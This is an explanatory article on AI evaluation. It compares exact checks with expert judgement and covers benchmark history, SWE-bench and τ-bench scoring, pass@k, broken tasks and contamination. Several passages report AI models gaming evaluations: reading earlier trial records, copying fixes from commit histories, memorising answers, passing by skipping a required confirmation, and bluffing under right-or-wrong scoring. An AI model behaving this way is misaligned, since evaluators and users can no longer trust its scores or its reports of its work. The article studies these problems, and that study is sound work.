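# Exact checks and expert judgement in evaluating AI systems

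## What are exact checks and expert judgement?

AI evaluation measures how well an AI system does a piece of work. Developers use it to find out whether a new version improves on the last, buyers use it to choose between products, and governments have begun to use it to decide whether a system is dangerous. The two main methods are exact checks and expert judgement. In an exact check, a program scores the work by a fixed rule. It might compare an answer with a key, run tests on software, or verify a formal proof line by line. In expert judgement, someone qualified in the field reads the work and gives a verdict, a rating, a ranking or a written critique.

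The terms used for both are fairly settled. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a January 2026 guide from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, defines a task as a single test with inputs and criteria for success, and a trial as one attempt at it. A grader is the program, person or AI model that assigns the score. An evaluation suite is a set of tasks with the graders and rules for running them, and a published suite is usually called a benchmark. The guide also distinguishes what a system writes from the outcome it produces. A flight-booking agent may say it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the airline's database, so a grader that reads only the agent's message can be wrong about whether the booking was made.

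Published scores for AI systems are nearly always averages. A system's output varies from one trial to the next, so a single success is weak evidence of reliability. A system that passes three trials in four has only a 42% chance of passing three in a row. Averaging over tasks also hides differences that matter to users. A score of 80% may come from a system that succeeds 80% of the time on every task, or from one that always succeeds on four tasks in five and always fails on the rest.

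### One contract, two graders

Suppose a small manufacturer is about to sign a 60-page agreement for the software that runs its factory. The director asks an AI system for a summary of at most two pages, including the notice period for leaving and the limit on what the supplier would have to pay if the software failed. Clause 8 renews the contract every year unless the customer gives notice at least 90 days before 1 May. Clause 12 caps the supplier's liability at £500,000, but under clause 31 the supplier is not liable for loss of data at all.

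A program can count the summary's pages, look for "90 days" and "£500,000", and confirm that every passage in quotation marks appears word for word in the contract, all in under a second. A lawyer would need perhaps an hour or two, most of it spent reading the contract. The lawyer would judge whether the summary includes a warning to the director about clause 31, which may matter more to a factory than the cap does, and whether someone with no legal training would understand the risk correctly after reading it.

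Correctness is whether the work meets its stated requirements. The director asked for the length, the notice period and the cap, so a summary that gets all three right is correct even if it never mentions clause 31. Quality is how well the work serves its purpose, including in ways the stated requirements don't cover. The director has to decide whether to sign, and a summary without clause 31 serves that purpose badly. Descript, a video-editing company that Anthropic uses as an example, makes roughly this distinction when it evaluates its editing agent: "don't break things, do what I asked, and do it well".

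A more specific request can turn a matter of expert judgement into one that an exact check can settle. If the director had asked for every exclusion of liability, leaving out clause 31 would have been a plain error, and a program with a list of the exclusions could have caught it. Much of the work in building a good exact check is noticing what quality depends on and writing it down as a requirement.

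Graders make two kinds of mistake. A false pass is unacceptable work that the grader accepts. For example, a summary that wrongly tells the director that the *supplier* must give 90 days' notice passes the program's check because it contains the string "90 days". A false failure is acceptable work that the grader rejects, such as a summary that gives the cap as "half a million pounds". Accepting more wordings can prevent false failures, but it can also cause false passes. A programmer might reasonably accept "three months" in place of "90 days". But three months before 1 May is 1 February, which in most years is only 89 days, so a director who relied on the summary would be a day late and bound for another year.

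Lawyers make both mistakes as well. A lawyer reading quickly may miss that the summary has £50,000 where the contract has £500,000, which the program would always catch. It is not always obvious whether the expert or the program is mistaken. Anthropic describes a flight-booking task on which its model Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy, got the customer a better result, and failed the test as written. From the customer's side that is a false failure, but an expert from the airline might well have agreed that the model failed.

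Reliability is the degree to which repeated scoring of the same work gives the same result. The program is perfectly reliable unless it has bugs. Two lawyers may disagree about how much detail a director needs, and the same lawyer may rate the same work differently a month later.

Validity is the degree to which a score measures what people say it measures. *Validity*, the opening chapter of the 2014 *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, applies the idea to the interpretation of a score for a particular use, rather than to the test itself. For example, a pass rate of 95% on the contract checks is good evidence that a system copies figures out of contracts accurately, but very weak evidence that it can do a junior lawyer's job. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 articles from machine-learning and language-processing conferences, applies the same idea to AI benchmarks,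 calling it construct validity, and warns that when it is low, a high score may be irrelevant or even misleading.

EBSCO, a publisher of reference works, notes that tests in general can be reliable without being valid. The contract program, for example, will return the same false pass every time it runs. Poor reliability also reduces validity. If two lawyers' ratings of the same summary hardly agree, the director can learn little from either rating.

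### From the answer key to the free verdict

Many graders fall between the string search and the lawyer's opinion, and they differ mainly in when the expert does the thinking. In answer matching, the expert does all of it beforehand. A lawyer reads the contract once and writes down the right figures, and a program can then compare ten thousand summaries with them. Tests check what the work does instead of how it is worded. A software test runs the code. A rough equivalent for the summary would be to give it to someone who has never seen the contract, ask them for the last safe date to give notice, and compare their answer with 31 January.

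A rubric is a written list of criteria, often with points, such as three for the warning about clause 31 and one for plain language. The lawyer still decides beforehand what matters, but a grader has to judge whether each summary meets each criterion. The grader can be a person or an AI judge, which is a language model used for grading. An AI judge is software, but it does not perform an exact check, because its verdict follows no fixed rule and can change between runs. At the opposite extreme from an exact check, a lawyer reads the summary without a list and decides whether it could go to the client, and only this grader is free to respond to faults or merits that nobody foresaw.

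According to Anthropic's guide, code-based graders are fast, cheap and reproducible, but they lack nuance and can reject valid answers that arrive in an unexpected form. Human graders are slow and expensive, but they supply the standard against which developers calibrate AI judges. The guide also says that in a good task, two experts would independently reach the same pass-or-fail verdict. This is sensible advice for designing tasks, but it steers a suite towards work on which experts agree, and they disagree about plenty of valuable work, probably including the contract summary. Experts do notice more than an exact check, which covers only what somebody thought to specify. Developers can only learn how large each of these drawbacks is by measuring it, and the answer may differ between code and contracts.

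### Why benchmarks took over

Machine learning strongly favoured cheap, repeatable evaluation, largely because of how research was funded. Koch and Peterson (2024), in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, describe an early field that judged its work as most sciences do, through peer review and slow consensus, while government funders gave large grants with little oversight. Speech recognition had an especially bad reputation. In 1969 John Pierce, an executive at Bell Labs, had likened its appeal to that of schemes for turning water into gasoline. In 1985 Allen Sears, a programme manager at the US military research agency DARPA, proposed a way to fund the subject without trusting anyone's promises. Researchers would compete on recordings new to their systems, and the most accurate system would win the grant.

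The first contest took place in March 1987. Pallett set out the rules for the National Bureau of Standards in *Test Procedures for the March 1987 DARPA Benchmark Tests*. Each system had to transcribe 100 recorded sentences. A sentence counted as correct only if every word was right and none were added or dropped. The teams also reported the percentage of individual words that were right. These two exact checks can give very different scores for the same transcript. The sentences averaged a little over eight words, so a system that got 95% of words right, with its errors scattered at random, would get about 65% of sentences right.

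Even this simple scoring needed a list of conventions. HONG-KONG was one word, BERING STRAIT was two, and "it's" became IT+S. The test also involved some judgement. In the live sessions, where visitors read sentences aloud, the people running the test could reject an utterance if they thought a cough or a rustle of paper had spoiled it. Pallett also warned that extensively reusing the test sentences to compare variants of a system amounts to training on the test, a problem that benchmarks would have for decades.

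Carnegie Mellon University entered a system of hand-written rules. The company BBN entered a hidden Markov model, a statistical method that theory-minded linguists had derided as "dumb engineering". BBN's system won narrowly, and the statistical approach won decisively the next year, after DARPA invited five more teams. Koch and Peterson write that everyone involved knew word accuracy was a crude measure, since it ignored meaning and gave a trivial word the same weight as a vital one. It still settled an argument that years of qualitative debate had not resolved.

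Exact checking also sped up the work. *Datasets*, a chapter of the textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning* by Solon Barocas, Moritz Hardt and Arvind Narayanan, quotes the researcher Kenneth Church on the DARPA programme. Church says that funding could start because the project was "glamour-and-deceit-proof", and that researchers who had at first objected to two tests a year were soon testing themselves every hour. A panel of experts could not have judged their work that often.

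The second turning point was the 2012 ImageNet contest, in which programs sorted photographs into 1,000 categories. Each photograph had one label, though it might show several things. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), the organisers' account, gives the example of a picture labelled "strawberry" that also contains an apple. The organisers therefore allowed five guesses per picture and counted the answer as right if any guess matched the label. A neural network called AlexNet was wrong on 16.4% of pictures, or 15.3% with extra training data, while the next team was wrong on 26.2%. Research on neural networks grew rapidly the following year.

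A program computed those error rates, but the labels came from people. According to *Datasets*, about 49,000 online workers in 167 countries looked at candidate pictures for the ImageNet collection and decided whether each one showed the thing in question. An answer key like this is human judgement, collected in advance and then fixed. That is fairly harmless when the question is whether a picture shows a strawberry, but less so when the people writing the key might have disagreed.

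According to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), benchmarks have grown from a tool for funding decisions into the dominant method of evaluating machine-learning models. But a benchmark becomes less useful as models improve. Current methods reach about 99.87% accuracy on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits from the 1990s, which leaves almost no improvement to measure.

### Hardt on what benchmarks are good for

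Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist and the author of a new book on the subject, calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning". Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), an interview from October, presents Hardt as believing that they are fundamentally broken but not beyond repair. (Its introduction also has the 1987 test helping to bring on the "AI winter", the collapse in funding. Koch and Peterson and *Datasets* both have the funding trouble first and the test as DARPA's response, which makes better sense of why Sears proposed it.)

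Hardt had made the argument at more length the year before, in the essay *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*. Textbooks told researchers to keep the test data hidden and use it once, at the end. Researchers instead put it on the internet and tuned their models against it for years. This statistical mistake should have made the scores worthless, and as absolute numbers they did turn out to be fragile. *Datasets* reports that when Benjamin Recht and three colleagues rebuilt the ImageNet test set by the original procedure, every model's accuracy fell, by an amount equal to about five years of progress. But the models that had done better on the old pictures also did better on the new ones. Rankings held even on ImageNot, a dataset designed to resemble ImageNet only in size. Hardt concludes that rankings, rather than scores, are the main scientific product of benchmarks.

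That defence is real but limited. A developer choosing between two designs needs a ranking, but the director with the contract needs to know whether the best available system is good enough to rely on, and can't tell that from a ranking.

Hardt also agrees with the critics on nearly everything, including that benchmarks narrow research, invite gaming, and transfer poorly to the real world. The methodology isn't mature either. NIST, the successor to the bureau that ran the 1987 tests, asked for comments until March 2026 on a draft guide to automated benchmarks. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes consistent practices for valid and reproducible AI evaluation as "only beginning to emerge".

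Hardt argues that language models have made even the rankings less reliable. The models train on much of the internet, so nobody outside the developer can tell how well a model's training has prepared it for a given test, and a worse model may rank higher because it was better prepared. Hardt proposes training every model on the same task-specific data before comparing them. Modern benchmarks also combine many tasks into a single ranking, so adding a few weak models can change which of the strong ones comes first.

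As models come to exceed the human evaluators who supply the answer keys, researchers run out of ways to test them, a difficulty Hardt calls existential. Using models to judge one another helps only to a limited extent. When the new model is at least as good as the judge, even the best statistical correction for the judge's bias reduces the number of human labels needed by at most half.

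## How does an exact check produce a score?

An exact check can be as simple as one line of code that searches a contract summary for "90 days". The exact checks behind published scores are more elaborate, but in most of them a program compares something the AI system produced with something prepared in advance. It might compare a final answer with a key, the behaviour of some software with the expected behaviour, or a database with a copy that shows how it should look when the job is finished.

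### Matching an answer to a key

Suppose the answer to a mathematics problem is 1/2. A language model usually writes out its working and gives the answer near the end, so the program has to extract it. Suites make this easier with an instruction to put the final answer in a marked box or after a set phrase. The program then normalises the answer, which means rewriting it in a standard form, for example by removing stray spaces or converting different ways of typing a fraction into one. Finally, it compares the result with the answer key.

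The comparison often has several stages. One checker tested in *Where the Verifier Fails* (Xin, 2026) first looks for an exact match between the two strings. If there is none, it converts both to numbers and accepts the answer if they differ by no more than one part in 10,000. If that fails too, it uses SymPy, a computer-algebra library, to check whether the two expressions are equal. This last stage can match an answer of n²/2 + n/2 to a key of n(n+1)/2, because subtracting one from the other and simplifying leaves zero.

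A correct answer can be marked wrong at any of these stages. Math-Verify, a widely used checking library from the AI company Hugging Face, accepts one half typed as a fraction in LaTeX, the typesetting language of mathematics, but rejects the same fraction followed by a full stop in both configurations that Xin tried. *TinyV* (2025) gives more examples, including a checker that rejected "f(x)=2x" because the answer key had spaces around the equals sign. According to Gupta and Joshi's survey of 58 studies, *Checking the Checkers* (2026), the extraction method alone can change a model's score on MATH, a collection of competition problems, by up to 10 points.

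A numerical tolerance has to allow for rounding without accepting wrong answers, and no single setting suits every question. Anthropic describes a grader that marked "96.12" wrong because the key was 96.124991…. A tolerance of one part in 10,000 would have accepted the answer, since the two numbers differ by about half that. But the same tolerance accepts 10,001 when the right answer is 10,000. Xin found that the checker with this rule rejected every off-by-one answer below 10,000 and accepted every one from 10,000 up. An error that small hardly matters in a measured voltage, but it makes the answer to a counting problem wrong.

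Some researchers have a language model make the comparison instead. *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (2026) uses a prompt that describes the model as a "Deterministic Mathematical Autograder". An AI judge's verdict can still vary, so "deterministic" is too strong, although having the answer key makes judging much easier.

### Multiple choice

Multiple choice avoids nearly all of these problems, because the program only has to compare two letters. But the score includes lucky guesses. On a test with four options per question, a system that can answer 60 out of 100 questions and guesses at random on the other 40 will score 70 on average.

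The wrong options often look less plausible than the right one, even to someone who doesn't know the answer, so a reader can't always correct a score by subtracting the marks expected from chance. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel, Hardt and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model to pick the right answer from the options without seeing the question. On MMLU, a suite that draws on human exams, it was right 39% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. On MMLU-Pro, which has ten options per question, it was right 41% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. GPT-4 Turbo wrote the additional wrong options for MMLU-Pro, which may have made them easier to recognise.

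These figures don't show that models rely on clues in the options when they can see the question. Chandak and colleagues trained their model specifically to find such clues, and without that training it got 23% on MMLU-Pro. The toolkit *BenchMarker* (2026) has a model answer from the options alone and then guess the missing question, which helps to distinguish picking the odd one out from inferring the question.

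Chandak and colleagues scored the same model on both the original MATH benchmark and a multiple-choice version. They measured how well each scoring method agreed with a rule-based check of the model's free answers, using Scott's π, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Multiple choice reached only 0.26, and 85% of its errors were false passes. A small language model that compared the free answers with the answer key reached 0.97. For questions with short answers, it seems clearly better to remove the options and match what the model writes against the key.

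### Running code against hidden tests

Two programs can do the same job with almost no lines in common, so comparing the text of a program with a reference solution is a poor way to score it. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, found that wrong programs often scored higher than right ones on BLEU, a standard measure of overlap between texts. Their test suite, HumanEval, instead runs the code written for each of 164 short problems, with an average of 7.7 tests per problem. Each test calls the program with a chosen input and compares the output with the expected one. For example, a function that adds one to every number in a list must turn [1, 2, 3] into [2, 3, 4].

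*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) applied the same idea to real software projects. The researchers collected about 90,000 pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project, from 12 popular Python projects. They kept those that maintainers had merged into the project, that resolved a reported issue such as a bug, and that changed the project's tests. They then ran the updated tests before and after applying the human fix, and discarded any task on which no test went from failing to passing. This left 2,294 tasks.

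The AI system receives the project as it was before the fix, along with the text of the issue. It sees neither the human fix nor the tests that came with it. When the system submits its own change, called a patch, a program applies the patch and runs two groups of hidden tests:

- Fail-to-pass tests failed because of the reported problem, and must now pass.
- Pass-to-pass tests already worked, and must still work.

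Most tasks have just one fail-to-pass test. A median of 51 other tests per task check that the patch hasn't broken anything. There is no partial credit, so a patch that fixes the bug but breaks one old feature scores the same as no patch. A system's overall score is the percentage of tasks it resolves.

In 2023 the best model, Claude 2, resolved 1.96% of the SWE-bench tasks. By January 2026, according to Anthropic, leading models were above 80% on SWE-bench Verified, a selection of 500 tasks that software developers had screened for clear descriptions and fair tests. The research group Epoch AI now labels that selection "Flawed" on its page *SWE-bench Verified*. Successors to SWE-bench mostly keep the design and change the tasks. The survey *Knowledge-Centric Automated Issue Resolution* (2026) lists versions for other programming languages, for issues that include images, and for longer jobs,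 such as SWE-bench Pro.

### Final states and formal proofs

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) checks what a customer-service agent has done to the database by the end of a conversation, because the agent can handle a request in too many ways for its messages to be compared with a script. In one task, a language model plays a customer who wants to return a water bottle and to exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. The shop's policy allows only one return or exchange per order. The customer will take whichever option saves more money, but wants to know both amounts. The agent passes if the only change to the shop's records is the return of the bottle and its messages include the figures "54.04" and "41.64".

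*EVA-Bench* (2026), a suite for voice agents, compares the expected database with the actual one by writing out both in the same standard order and computing a hash of each, a short code that will almost certainly differ if anything in the data differs. The agent passes if the hashes match. The suite checks the customer's sign-in separately because some tasks allow several valid ways of signing in, and a single expected database could match only one of them.

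This state check therefore requires a task with exactly one acceptable result. Yao and colleagues rewrote their customers' instructions until each task met this requirement, running each retail task more than 40 times to find ambiguities. Such checks suit refunds and bookings. The OSWorld suite, which tests agents that operate a whole computer, uses scripts to inspect the files, settings and database contents the agent leaves behind. A script can easily confirm that a presentation exists and has ten slides, but it can't easily judge whether the presentation is good.

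In a formal proof, the author writes the statement and every step in a language such as Lean. A program then checks that each step follows by fixed rules from the axioms or from results already proved. One invalid step makes the whole proof fail, and a proof that passes establishes the formal statement exactly as written.

### Counting several attempts

All these checks score one attempt at a time, so a suite that allows several needs a way to combine the results. Suppose an agent tries a task n = 10 times and succeeds c = 3 times. The usual summary for code is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. Chen and colleagues estimate it as

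pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. For k = 2, there are C(10, 2) = 45 possible pairs of attempts, and C(7, 2) = 21 of those pairs contain two failures. So the chance of at least one success in two attempts is 1 − 21/45, or 0.53.

The chance that *both* attempts succeed is much lower. Only C(3, 2) = 3 of the 45 pairs contain two successes, which gives 3/45, or about 0.07. Yao and colleagues call this measure pass^k. Both measures are calculated for each task, then averaged over all tasks in the suite.

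The success rate of 0.3 is only an estimate from ten attempts. One could use it to calculate 1 − 0.7², which gives 0.51, but Chen and colleagues show that this shortcut gives too low a result on average, whereas the formula that counts pairs is right on average. They made 200 attempts per problem to estimate pass@k for values of k up to 100.

Pass@k suits work where extra attempts take little time or compute and there is a way to check whether each one succeeded, such as a programmer's own tests or a proof checker. Without such a check, pass@k is misleading. One of Chen and colleagues' models solved 37.7% of HumanEval with a single attempt per problem, and 77.5% with 100 attempts when the researchers used the suite's tests to select a correct one. When they instead selected the attempt to which the model had assigned the highest average probability, it solved only 44.5%, so most of the gain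 from making 100 attempts depended on having the tests.

Pass^k suits work that has to succeed every time, such as customer service. On the retail tasks in τ-bench, GPT-4o succeeded about 61% of the time on a single attempt, but its pass^8, the chance of succeeding on all eight attempts at a task, was only about 25%. If every task had carried the same 61% chance of success, pass^8 would have been about 2%, so the agent must have been very reliable on some tasks and poor on others.

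### Why right-or-wrong scoring rewards guessing

Most exact checks give one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else, so "I don't know" scores the same as a wrong answer. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), most of them at OpenAI, argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that this is one reason models state falsehoods with confidence. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday, adding that it should answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different wrong dates. A random date has about one chance in 365 of earning the point and "I don't know" has none, so abstaining is never the best choice under this scoring, however unsure the system is.

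Kalai and colleagues looked at ten popular evaluations. Nine, including SWE-bench, scored each piece of work as right or wrong and gave no credit for admitting ignorance. The exception was WildBench, where a language model grades the work against a rubric.

Their remedy is to subtract points for wrong answers and to tell the system so. The instructions would ask it to answer only if it is more than t confident, and a wrong answer would cost t/(1−t) points. A system with probability p of being right can then expect

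p − (1−p) × t/(1−t)

points from answering, which is more than zero exactly when p is greater than t. At a threshold of 80%, a wrong answer costs four points. (For a threshold of 75% the paper gives a penalty of two points, which is a slip. The formula gives three.)

With no penalty for wrong answers, the system that knows 60 answers and guesses the other 40 on a four-option test scores 70 on average, while a system that knows the same 60 and leaves the rest blank scores 60. If each wrong answer loses a third of a point, the guesser also averages 60. If each loses four points, it averages minus 50. Human exams have used such penalties for years, including India's engineering entrance exams and, formerly, the American SAT.

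Researchers differ on whether to tell the system being tested about the penalty. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) applies the four-point version, without announcing it, to products that answer questions from a collection of documents. This suits measuring how often a product guesses by default instead of answering "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues want the threshold stated because a hidden one makes the ranking partly arbitrary, since harsher penalties favour cautious systems over bold ones. They also accept that right, wrong and "I don't know" are crude categories, under which a wrong birthday loses as many points as a wrong dose of medicine.

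The arithmetic is hard to dispute, but it is less clear how much of models' bluffing it explains. Scoring can affect a model only if developers train on the benchmark or use it to decide which model to release. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) separates these two routes, and changing a leaderboard's scoring mainly affects the choice of which model to release. Kalai and colleagues themselves trace many errors to pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a large body of text, before anyone gives it a benchmark. Their argument has still had wide attention, and a version of it, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, appeared in *Nature* in May 2026.

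### When a pass means success

A pass shows that the work satisfied the check. It also shows that the system completed the task, provided the specification is complete, the reference is right, the tests cover the requirement, and the system used only permitted means.

A complete specification covers everything that matters and everything the program checks. If it omits something that matters, a system can pass with work that serves its user badly, like the contract summary without clause 31. Good work can fail if the program checks something the specification omits. Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, found a task whose issue described a fault with negative hours, while the hidden tests also covered negative minutes. They counted the task as defective but called their own standard strict, and a careful programmer might well have fixed both. Anthropic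 reports a clearer case from the evaluation group METR, in which several tasks told agents to reach a certain score but the grader required them to exceed it, so models that followed the instructions lost marks.

The reference has to be right as well. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) describes a task from τ²-Bench, the successor to τ-bench, in which a customer asks to cancel two flight reservations and to know the total cost of any others. The two remaining reservations cost $402 and $306. The agent made the cancellations correctly and gave the total as $708, but it failed because the reference required the figure 1,628, which included the flights the customer had just cancelled. A wrong reference can also produce a false pass, if a system makes the same mistake as the person who wrote it.

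Tests can't detect errors in behaviour they don't exercise. SWE-bench runs only the test files that the human fix changed, as *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) explains, so a patch can break a feature tested in other files and still pass. Running the project's full set of tests would catch some of these patches, but not bugs that no test covers. Writing more tests also helps, but Brand and Denain warn against tests so specific that only the original human fix could pass them. Such tests would wrongly fail other correct patches.

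Finally, a system can get the right result in a way that defeats the purpose of the test. A software project normally comes with a record of its changes, which for an old issue includes the human fix. When Epoch AI runs SWE-bench Verified, it therefore deletes the record after the date of the issue and blocks internet access. Anthropic found that Claude had gained an unfair advantage on some internal tasks by reading the records of earlier trials.

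A check on the final state can't detect a broken rule that leaves the result unchanged. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that an agent could process a return without asking the customer to confirm it, which breaks the shop's rules, and still pass. Anthropic advises against fixing this by requiring a fixed sequence of steps, since agents often find valid routes that the suite's designers didn't think of. It is usually better to test for what the rules forbid, such as a return with no confirmation before it, and let the agent choose the rest of its route.

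## How often are exact checks wrong?

In February 2026 OpenAI advised other developers to measure coding ability with SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the advice in July. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the suite's 731 public tasks are broken, meaning that good work can fail them or bad work can pass.

The company ran an automated filter over the instructions, the hidden tests and models' attempts at each task. The filter flagged 286 tasks, which then went through two separate reviews. In one, AI agents inspected each project and ran its tests several times before a researcher made the final decision. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the suite. In the other, five experienced software engineers examined each task and formed their own view before looking at the filter's analysis. They found 249 broken tasks, or 34.1%.

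Both figures leave out anything the filter missed, since nobody reviewed the other 445 tasks. But the engineers saw only flagged tasks, which may have made them more likely to find fault. Two screens that covered every task gave similar results. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026) used two language models to compare each task's tests with its instructions, and both models rated the tests too strict on 35% of tasks. *SWEPatchTest* (2026) used a language model to score the quality of the tests, followed by human review, and kept only 461 of the 731 tasks. The same screen kept 278 of 300 tasks from SWE-bench Multilingual and 110 of 113 from a suite called DeepSWE, so coding suites don't have to be this faulty.

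### Four ways to break a task

*Overly strict tests* enforce details that aren't in the instructions. One task in SWE-bench Verified is to make a diagram tool take account of Python's type hints. The hidden tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name the original programmer chose. A working fix without a function of that name fails before the first test runs. In another task, from the web framework Django, a form crashes when someone submits an enormous year. The task is only to stop the crash, but the test requires the form to return exactly "0-0-0".

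*Underspecified prompts* leave out something that the hidden tests require and that a programmer couldn't reasonably infer. One pull request to SymPy fixed three separate problems in a single function. The task made from it describes only one of them, but the tests cover all three.

*Low-coverage tests* check too little, so incomplete work passes. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, posted on the forum LessWrong the day after OpenAI's February recommendation, describes an audit of 100 random tasks done with Claude's help. In one task, users should be able to register with an invitation and no email address, but both tests supply an email address. OpenAI's two reviews differed most on low coverage. The engineers' review listed it as the main fault in 9.4% of the suite's tasks, and the agents' review in 4.1%.

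*Misleading prompts* point the system towards the wrong behaviour or contradict the tests. The LessWrong audit found such a contradiction in a project with an "is not one of" operator. The number 3 is not one of 5, 3.14159 and 4, so the operator should return true. But the test expects false, because the project had a bug when its programmers wrote the test, so a system that implements the operator correctly fails.

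### Scoring 80% on a suite that is 30% broken

The best models' score on the public tasks of SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% within eight months. A score of 80.3% means passing 587 tasks, but the agents counted only 531 sound tasks and the engineers only 482. A model with that score must therefore have passed at least 56 broken tasks by the agents' count, or at least 105 by the engineers', even if it solved every sound one.

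Some broken tasks are easy to pass. Between 30 and 69 of them have low-coverage tests, which make a task easier than it should be. A system can also pass an overly strict test if it happens to make the same choice as the original programmer, and models often do. Aggarwal and Hu's judges objected to four tasks in SWE-bench Verified that human reviewers had cleared. Each task did require an arbitrary detail, such as the exact wording of an error message, but nearly all the leading systems passed them.

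A model can also pass a test by remembering the solution. OpenAI's announcement of GPT-5.5 has a note about evidence of memorization beside its SWE-bench Pro score, as Ganhotra (2026) points out in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*. Some models also copied solutions from the projects' commit histories, which led the testing company Artificial Analysis to drop the suite, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. OpenAI hasn't published its verdicts on individual tasks, so nobody outside the company can work out how much each of these problems contributed.

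### The earlier audit of SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI helped select the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Its paper *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 of them, chosen because the company's o3 model had not solved them consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked every fault they reported. The reviewers found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138 tasks. Of the 138 tasks, 35.5% had overly strict tests, 18.8% had tests of behaviour that the instructions didn't mention, and 5.1% had other problems.

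The 59.4% figure covers only the hard tasks, of which 82 were faulty. If the other 362 tasks in SWE-bench Verified were all sound, 16.4% of the suite would be faulty. That is still well above the 5–10% that Epoch AI had estimated, even though three developers had screened every task for these problems.

Aggarwal and Hu's two judges read all 500 tasks and flagged 23% for overly strict tests. On a separate set of tasks with known answers, the judges had caught 89% of the overly strict ones and wrongly flagged 4% of the sound ones. To check the flags, the researchers had a language model loosen the disputed requirement in each flagged task, then reran 2,186 patches that had failed the original tests. The patches came from the 30 leading systems, and 61% of them passed the looser tests.

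Loosening a test lets more work pass whether or not the original was too strict. For comparison, Aggarwal and Hu also forced the model to loosen tests that neither judge had flagged, and 29% of failed patches then passed. A patch can also be wrong in the part that the looser test no longer checks, so the 61% that passed after flagged tests were loosened is an upper limit on how many deserved to pass. The model that loosened the tests was also one of the two judges, which makes the confirmation less independent. Even so, the difference between 61% and 29% is hard to explain unless many of the flagged tests were rejecting good work.

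### Contamination

OpenAI's other reason for abandoning SWE-bench Verified was contamination, the presence of test material in a model's training data. The tasks and their fixes come from public projects that many AI developers use for training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. One of them, from Django, required a parameter called `edit_only` that wasn't in the instructions. The model's written reasoning included the detail that Django had added such a parameter in about version 4.1.

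To see how widespread this was, OpenAI used GPT-5 to prompt three models about every task, varying the approach over 15 turns. All three could reproduce the human fix, or specific wording from the instructions, for at least some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced the details of one fix, including the line numbers, when given only the task's identifier. GPT-5 had access to the fix while prompting, so a second model checked the strongest cases to make sure GPT-5's prompts hadn't revealed too much.

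This is good evidence that the models had seen some of the tasks, but it doesn't show how many points the exposure added. Comparing leaked with unleaked material gives an idea of how large the effect might be. Pasternak, Langley and colleagues (2026), in *Can Coding Agents Write and Transpile Unit Tests?*, cite an experiment in which 12 models wrote tests for Python functions. Their average success rate was 48.4% on functions whose existing tests might have leaked into training data, and 12.7% on functions whose tests had not. Some of that difference could be because the second group was harder.

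Contamination also makes strict tests more damaging. A model trained on the fix can reproduce the name `edit_only`, which a model working from the instructions alone has to guess. Strict tests therefore lower scores overall and also favour the models that have memorised the most.

### Do the tests notice a bug?

Researchers have looked harder for good work that fails than for bad work that passes, partly because people are more likely to investigate a failure than a pass. False passes were a problem in automated program repair long before language models. Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Patch correctness in automated program repair*, describe an early experiment on the interpreter for the programming language PHP, in which the patched interpreter was used to help judge its own tests.

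*What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) summarises two studies of SWE-bench. In the first, a manual review of 251 patches from one system, 12.75% were wrong but had passed the tests. In about a third of the cases, the issue contained the complete solution. The second study found that an average of 7.8% of passing patches from three systems on SWE-bench Verified were wrong.

*SWE-ABS* (2026) goes further by writing new tests to catch bad patches. It first adds tests for code that the human fix affects but the original tests never run. A language model then writes plausible but wrong patches that pass the existing tests, and the researchers add tests that reject them. According to Aggarwal and Hu, the stronger tests rejected about 20% of the previously accepted patches from the 30 leading systems. Some of the rejected patches may have been correct, because new tests can also be too strict.

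SWE-ABS adapts an older method, mutation testing, which measures how well tests catch bugs by deliberately adding bugs to the code. Suppose a shop gives free delivery on orders of £50 or more. A mutation tool changes "at least 50" to "more than 50" in the code and runs the tests again. If a test fails, it has caught the bug, or "killed the mutant". If the tests only try orders of £20 and £80, they still pass, even though they run the altered line. The mutation score is the share of these small bugs that the tests catch. Some edits don't change what the code does, so even ideal tests may fall short of 100%.

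In November 2026, Pasternak and colleagues applied mutation testing to 240 open-source projects in Python, C++ and Rust, inserting up to 120 bugs in each. The projects' own human-written tests ran 76% of the lines of code on average but caught only 62.5% of the bugs. The researchers then deleted those tests and had three coding agents write new ones. The agents' tests caught between 72% and 82% of the bugs, although their advantage was smaller on larger projects.

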